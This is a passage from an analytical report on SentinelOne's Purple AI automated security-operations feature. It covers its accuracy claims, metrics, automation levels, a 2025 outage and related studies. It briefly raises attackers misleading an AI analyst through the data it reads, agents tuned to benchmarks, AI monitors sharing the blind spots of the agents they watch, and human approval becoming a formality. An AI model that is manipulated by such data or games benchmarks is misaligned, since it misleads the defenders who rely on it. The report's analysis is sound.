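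The customer count also includes companies that switched the feature on while it was free. SentinelOne's next quarterly results, published on 3 December, covered the first weeks of paid use. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SentinelOne Q3 2027* (2026) reported revenue of $315 million and annual recurring revenue of $1.28 billion, up 21 percent. Readers cannot tell from these company-wide totals how many trial users later paid, or whether the verdicts were right.

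Weingarten said that the median time people take to investigate an alert had fallen from 50 minutes to about five. A large reduction is plausible, because reading a finished timeline is much quicker than building one. But its size depends on the starting point, which Corde had estimated at 20 to 30 minutes in June. From 25 minutes, a drop to five would save 20 minutes per alert instead of 45. The marketing page lists a 55 percent cut in investigation time, which looks like the remediation figure from the older IDC study again.

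Weingarten described a comparison of the system's verdicts with those of analysts at "a couple" of large customers, which ran for close to two months. He said it showed "staggering alignment" between the two. SentinelOne then deployed the feature gradually, investigating close to 100,000 alerts in the first couple of weeks, and he said the accuracy rate held.

Comparing verdicts on real alerts is a better method than asking customers for their impressions, which SentinelOne did in 2024. The comparison is most informative if the analysts reached their verdicts before seeing the software's. Confirming that accuracy held across 100,000 alerts would also require an independent investigation of at least a random sample of them.

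Weingarten went further and said the system investigates "better than what every human team can do." Alignment with analysts can't establish that, because when their verdicts are the standard, a system that catches an attack they missed loses points. Showing that software is better than people requires cases with known answers, such as staged attacks, or an independent expert to settle the disagreements.

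### Why agreement is not enough

A system can agree with analysts at a high rate and still be useless, even when the analysts are always right. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe Purple AI's performance.

Suppose 1 percent of 10,000 alerts are real attacks. A system that labels every alert a false positive would match the analysts' verdicts on 9,900 of them, or 99 percent, and miss all 100 attacks.

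Purple AI's automatic investigations start from alerts that other software has already judged malicious, so the share of real attacks may be much higher. If 9,000 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks, a system that calls every alert real will agree with the analysts 90 percent of the time and miss nothing, but it will also fail to clear any of the 1,000 false alarms. If its verdicts trigger responses, it could disconnect 1,000 healthy machines. A system that clears every false alarm but misses 1,000 of the attacks would also score 90 percent.

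| Share of alerts that are real | What the system does | Agreement with analysts | Attacks missed | False alarms called attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Calls every alert false | 99% | 100 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 |
| 90% | Calls every alert real | 90% | 0 of 9,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| 90% | Clears all false alarms but misses some attacks | 90% | 1,000 of 9,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

Statisticians sometimes correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. The two systems that always give the same answer score zero, and the third scores about 0.62. Kappa therefore identifies the systems that aren't investigating anything, but a buyer who saw only the 0.62 still wouldn't know about the 1,000 missed attacks.

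A buyer therefore needs to know the share of real attacks that the system labels false and the share of false alarms that it labels real. The share of "unknown" verdicts also matters, because a system can look more accurate by returning "unknown" on hard cases. The number of real attacks in the test matters just as much, because a system that caught all 30 attacks in a trial could still have a miss rate of nearly one in ten, at 95 percent confidence. The buyer also needs the proportion of real attacks among the alerts tested, because the same error rates produce very different numbers of mistakes at a company where most alerts are false alarms.

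SentinelOne's June and August releases and its launch blog post include none of these rates, and there appears to be no outside test of the feature. The omission matters because, at 8,500 investigations a day, even a system that was right 99 percent of the time would give 85 wrong verdicts.

Elastic, which sells a competing security platform, does publish an accuracy figure. It reports that AI verdicts in its own operations center are correct 92 percent of the time, up from 60 percent. Elastic attributes the improvement to better context, not a different model. Its agents now read the investigation guide for each detection rule, the reasons analysts gave for closing similar cases in the past 30 days, and user information from Workday, a personnel system. Elastic measured its own product, and a single accuracy rate has the weakness shown in the table, but customers can at least question a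 published figure.

SentinelOne's standard license, in the version dated 14 May 2026, forbids customers to publish "any performance information or analysis" about the platform without express permission. It also bars them from testing how well the platform works, except in coordination with SentinelOne while they are considering a subscription. Such clauses are common in commercial software, and this one does not stop SentinelOne from commissioning an independent test. But under these restrictions, a lack of published complaints from customers is weak evidence of accuracy.

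### Reactions from partners

Most of the outside comment in October came from companies that sell or run SentinelOne's products. In *SentinelOne’s AI Security Surge Driving ‘Separation’ From The Pack* (Alspach, 2026), Tristan Tarpinian of GuidePoint Security, a launch partner for SentinelOne's new AI services program, called the company "really at the forefront." Ryan O'Connell of Optiv also placed SentinelOne among a small group of leaders, but said of the market in general that "everybody's overselling their capabilities."

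Sundhar Annamalai of LevelBlue, which provides managed security services for SentinelOne customers, was more cautious. He said customers are "not ready to have hands off the wheel" and want people to guide the response to an incident. LevelBlue makes money by supplying those people, so it has a financial interest in this view, but it also deals with customers during incidents. Annamalai's view helps explain why SentinelOne made automatic response optional.

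In *SentinelOne FY27 Sales Kick Off Recap*, a security specialist at WWT, another reseller, was excited about the products but worried that relying too heavily on AI could weaken the skills and curiosity that investigators need. An analyst would use those same skills to catch a wrong verdict.

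## How far security operations should be automated

By the end of 2026, customers could let Purple AI investigate an alert, reach a verdict and respond, or handle the response themselves. Gathering evidence, reaching a verdict and acting on it are separate decisions, and mistakes do far more harm in some than in others, but vendors call all of this "autonomous."

### What a mistake costs

Gathering evidence is the safest step to automate because searching records changes nothing on the network. A bad search does harm mainly by leading to a wrong verdict, which can end an investigation too early, whereas a wrong action interrupts the business immediately.

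Suppose an attacker uses a stolen password to enter a company's file server at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The software searches only the last hour of login records, misses an earlier login from an unfamiliar country and labels the alert a false positive. An analyst with the same incomplete evidence might have searched further back. Few teams reopen dismissed alerts, so the attacker has at least the rest of the weekend, and probably longer.

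Suppose a hospital's new backup program rewrites thousands of files on the server that holds medication records. This looks like ransomware, so the security software labels the alert a true positive and disconnects the server. Nurses then cannot look up doses until someone reconnects it. If the software had only given its verdict, an analyst could have recognized the backup in a minute and left the server connected.

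Whether software should act without approval depends on the consequences of acting or waiting, as well as on its accuracy. Let p be the chance that the alert is real, D the extra damage an attack would do while the software waited for approval, and C the cost of the interruption if the alert is false. Acting at once is better on average when p × D exceeds (1 − p) × C, or equivalently, when p exceeds C ÷ (C + D). The dollar figures below are illustrative.

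| Action | Cost if the alert is false (C) | Extra damage from waiting (D) | Act without asking if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop at night | $200 | $20,000 | 1% |
| Isolate a vital server by day, when an analyst answers in ten minutes | $100,000 | $20,000 | 83% |
| Isolate the same server at night, when nobody answers for six hours | $100,000 | $300,000 | 25% |

Whether an action is reckless or sensible can depend on the time of day. The formula treats each alert separately, so it doesn't account for the risk that one faulty rule could isolate a hundred servers at once. A customer who allows automatic isolation should therefore limit how many machines the software can disconnect in an hour.

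### SentinelOne's five levels

SentinelOne's *Autonomous SOC Is a Journey, Not a Destination* describes a maturity model with five levels. At Level 0, people do nearly everything, and at Level 1, fixed rules start some investigations and responses. Level 2 adds AI assistants such as Purple AI, which answers plain-language questions.

At Level 3, software would write detection rules, suggest verdicts and take lower-risk actions, such as opening a ticket or making a user log in again. People would still make the higher-risk decisions about containing an attack. At Level 4, software would run the whole process with minimal human intervention. SentinelOne wrote that the timing and possibility of Level 4 were "still in question" and might depend on artificial general intelligence. It described a SOC with no people as "at best, many years away."

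No single automation level fit Purple AI in December 2026. For eligible alerts, it gathers evidence and reaches a verdict without human help, which is at least Level 3. If the customer requires approval for every response, it takes fewer actions on its own than Level 3 allows. But a customer can also approve a policy that suspends accounts automatically, which is similar to revoking stolen credentials, one of SentinelOne's examples of Level 4.

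The model is more useful as a list of tasks than as a sequence of levels. SentinelOne's endpoint software has blocked and quarantined malware by default for years. Few people would call that a radical loss of human control, because stopping one file is a narrow action that is usually easy to reverse.

### The case for more autonomy

Weingarten argued at SentinelOne's October 2026 conference that people can no longer count on seeing a threat before it does damage. He described an attack as having a clock that runs from the first suspicious action to the first harmful consequence (Alspach, 2026, *SentinelOne CEO's 5 Boldest AI Statements At OneCon 2026*). If that interval is ten minutes, an analyst who arrives after twenty can only limit further damage. Weingarten also acknowledged that "speed without accuracy amplifies a mistake," which is the main risk in his argument.

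There are also more alerts than people can examine. Organizations can see up to 232 incidents a day and never resolve 51 percent of them, according to internal Microsoft measurements in Freitas and Gharib (2026), *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*. Analysts may have looked briefly at some of the unresolved incidents without closing the record, but they probably never looked at many of the others.

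SentinelOne cites thin staffing on nights and weekends as a reason to automate investigation. Thin staffing is also the best argument for automating the response, because a five-minute investigation at 2 a.m. saves little time if its recommendation waits until 8 a.m. for approval.

AI is also helping attackers. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks," software for security testing that can run an attack step by step with a cheap AI model. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October. These frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

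The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses was new, and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. These findings are hard to reconcile with Weingarten's claim that AI had "shattered" every assumption of security. A company with forgotten passwords and unpatched servers should therefore fix those before it buys an autonomous SOC.

Automatic investigation can still be useful, since many organizations know good practice but fail to follow it. The current frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect but can give a team more alerts to investigate. The NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

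Attackers may soon have much better tools. On 1 December, the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC still advised organizations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

### Objections and replies

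Gartner, a research firm that many companies consult before buying software, has predicted that there will never be an autonomous SOC. A reseller's page for its *Predict 2025* quotes Gartner as writing that people "will always contribute critical skills." The summary of Gartner's *SOC automation challenges and the reality of AI integration* (2025) calls full autonomy impossible and recommends improving individual tasks rather than automating the whole process.

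SentinelOne responded in June 2026 that Gartner now had a name for what SentinelOne was selling, the "Integrated Security Operations Center." The name is weak support for autonomy because it describes how detection, investigation and response fit together, and a fully staffed team could run such a center. Gartner's prediction also does little to settle how far to automate. It rules out replacing everyone, which SentinelOne does not promise, and doesn't help a customer decide whether software should isolate a laptop.

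Forrester, another research firm, made more specific objections in *The "Autonomous SOC" Is A Pipe Dream*. It argued that automation suits simple, repeatable work, while a SOC faces constantly changing attacks. Each step added to an automated workflow reduces the range of cases it fits, which helps explain why teams struggle to get value from more than five to ten such workflows. Forrester also argued that attackers will always find ways around the rules built into a tool.

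The point about workflows is outdated because Purple AI can choose its next search based on what it has just found. Forrester's claim that technology is "simply not capable of human ingenuity" is also outdated, given what AI models can now do in hacking tests. Forrester's warning that automation can make complex systems less resilient still holds. A flexible system handles more cases than a fixed workflow, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

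Automation may also remove the work that junior analysts learn from. According to a vendor's page for Gartner's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC*, Gartner expects security operations teams to have 50 percent more engineers than analysts by 2028, and AI-supported "case validation" to absorb the entry-level triage job. Defenders of automation reply that triage is monotonous and that juniors could spend the time on harder problems, but this depends on employers giving them those problems. A partial remedy is to have juniors investigate a random sample of alerts before they see the software's verdicts, which gives them practice and lets the employer estimate the software's error rate.

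Human approval can become a formality. Suppose Purple AI's recommendations are right 98 percent of the time and an analyst reviews 50 a day. The analyst will see one mistake a day on average, and approving without reading will almost always turn out fine. Over-reliance was a central concern among the 25 SOC practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Teams can reduce the problem by requiring approval only for consequential actions and by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong recommendation.

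Gartner's Dennis Xu has suggested using AI agents to monitor other agents, though he told Cybersecurity Dive that this is further off. A monitoring agent would help less if it used the same model and records as the agent it monitors, because it might make the same mistakes.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that a person must weigh each defensive action and answer for it, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. He said attackers get a clear signal when an exploit works, while defenders often cannot tell whether an action succeeded. Defenders also act on live systems, so a bad firewall rule can cause the same disruption as an attack.

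The reply is that a person can answer for a policy instead of each action, as administrators already do for firewalls that block traffic automatically. This works only if the person who wrote the policy could foresee what it would do. The NCSC's framework for judging this rates an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Making one user log in again rates well on all five. Disconnecting the hospital's server rates badly on impact and criticality, even though someone can reconnect it. Letting a language model choose the next step in a workflow makes any action less predictable.

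Chismon recommended starting with low-risk uses of automation, such as summarizing threat intelligence. He said that agentic defense was not yet ready to be relied on, though the NCSC is itself developing Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses.

Attackers may also try to mislead an AI analyst through the data it reads, a risk that Freitas and Gharib acknowledge for Microsoft's system.

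### The outage of 29 May 2025

An automatic action harmed SentinelOne's own platform on 29 May 2025. At 13:37 UTC, a control system deleted network routes that connected the parts of the platform. The company was already replacing this system, but the creation of a new account triggered it. The system compared the live network settings with its outdated record of the correct ones, treated the differences as errors and restored an empty list of routes, according to SentinelOne's root-cause report (2025).

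Engineers identified the missing routes after 50 minutes but needed more than five and a half hours to finish restoring them by hand. In the meantime, customers could not log in to the management console or reach SentinelOne's services through their own programs. SentinelOne's managed-service staff also could not see customers' systems.

The outage shows how software that has permission to make changes, but has incorrect information about what is normal, can make a change in one step that takes people hours to undo. It is not evidence about the accuracy of Purple AI's verdicts, because a language model did not cause it. Customers also lost access to the console they would use to correct a mistake, so a customer whose laptop had been wrongly isolated that morning could not have reconnected it from there. Purple AI runs on the same platform, so a similar failure today would probably stop its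 investigations too.

The outage does, however, support letting the software on customers' computers block attacks on its own. SentinelOne reported that the computers stayed protected because this software can detect and block attacks without the cloud or a person. If every block had needed approval from the console, they would have been exposed for most of the day. SentinelOne's remedies included better automation for recovery and measures to stop the old system from being triggered again.

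### How comparable tools have performed

Much of the controlled evidence comes from Microsoft's studies of its own Security Copilot. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organizations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, using 95,522 incidents from March to August 2024. It measured how the time to resolve an incident changed in each group.

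By the third month, resolution times had fallen 30 percent at organizations that adopted Copilot relative to those that had not. The difference was not statistically significant in the first two months and only barely so in the third, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as a half. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that organizations that bought Copilot may also have hired staff or bought other tools. Their main analysis excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which probably included some of the most serious, and did not measure whether analysts reached the right conclusions.

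Microsoft's randomized trials of Security Copilot avoid the bias of comparing people who chose to buy the tool with those who did not. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that in one trial of 149 novices, those using Copilot were 26 percent faster and 7 percent more accurate, though the trial was not blinded. In another trial, IT administrators using Copilot were 30 percent faster and 35 percent more accurate, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024).

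These results come from people using an assistant built on an earlier generation of models. They make it more plausible that Purple AI saves analysts time, but they cannot show that its verdicts are safe to accept without reading them.

The same survey describes a study of more modest chatbot use in a working SOC, covering 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organization sent to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31 percent of the queries concerned understanding or writing commands, and 22 percent concerned writing or editing text. The analysts mostly made the security decisions themselves, partly because the chatbot could not search the company's records and so lacked the information to give a verdict.

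*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, found that fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or added errors. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together took less effort and were easier to read. In the interviews with 25 practitioners, most valued language models for routine work such as reports, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. Those interviews measure trust, which may lag behind what current models can do.

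Benchmarks test the software without a person. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) built *ExCyTIn-Bench* on a database of 57 log tables from a controlled Microsoft cloud environment. They mapped how pieces of evidence were connected, then had a language model write 7,542 questions that each start from one piece and have another as the answer. An AI agent has to query the database to get from one to the other. This is close to what Purple AI does when it follows an account from one machine to the next. But every question has an answer in the logs, whereas someone investigating a false alarm has to recognize that there is nothing more to find.

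CyberSOCEval, a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, tests malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports, which are further from Purple AI's work. Newer benchmarks cover more of the job. They include the *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026) for threat hunting and *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026). Purple AI appears to have no published score on any of these benchmarks. A score for Claude or GPT alone would be a poor substitute, since SentinelOne adds its own models, data and instructions. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) warns that developers can tune an agent to a benchmark's fixed format, and that small errors can build up over a long investigation.

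The closest comparison is the Microsoft agent that Freitas and Gharib describe. It runs continuously and searches incidents that already have alerts for malicious activity the alerts missed. Like Purple AI, it forms hypotheses and looks for evidence for and against them. Over 120 days, customers at 208 organizations graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80 percent correct. The false alarms included harmless administrative work that resembled an attack, like the Group Policy refresh on "TheBorg." Customers chose which alerts to grade, so the rate for all alerts could be higher or lower.

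Microsoft also tested how much the agent misses. Researchers took ten complex incidents, hid the alerts from one phase of each attack and checked whether the agent could recover the activity from the remaining records. With GPT-5.4, 97 percent of what it reported was correct, but it found only about 66 percent of what they had hidden. Without the loop of hypotheses and searches, those figures fell to 64 and 44 percent. The loop helps, but ten incidents is a small sample, and high precision is easier to achieve when every case is a real attack.

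The median investigation of a single incident took 28 minutes. That is useful for incidents nobody would otherwise investigate, but too slow to stop an attack that does its damage in ten minutes. The median cost of model usage was $2.04. This excludes computing and storage, so it is not directly comparable with Purple AI's $28.80 list price.

Purple AI may do better than 80 percent, since it starts from alerts already rated critical and malicious. If 80 percent of its true-positive verdicts were right, the illustrative thresholds above would favor automatically isolating a laptop, or a vital server at night, but not a vital server by day. For dismissed alerts, the 66 percent figure is more worrying, because an agent that overlooks a third of the malicious activity in a known attack could also overlook the one record that would have changed a "false positive" verdict.
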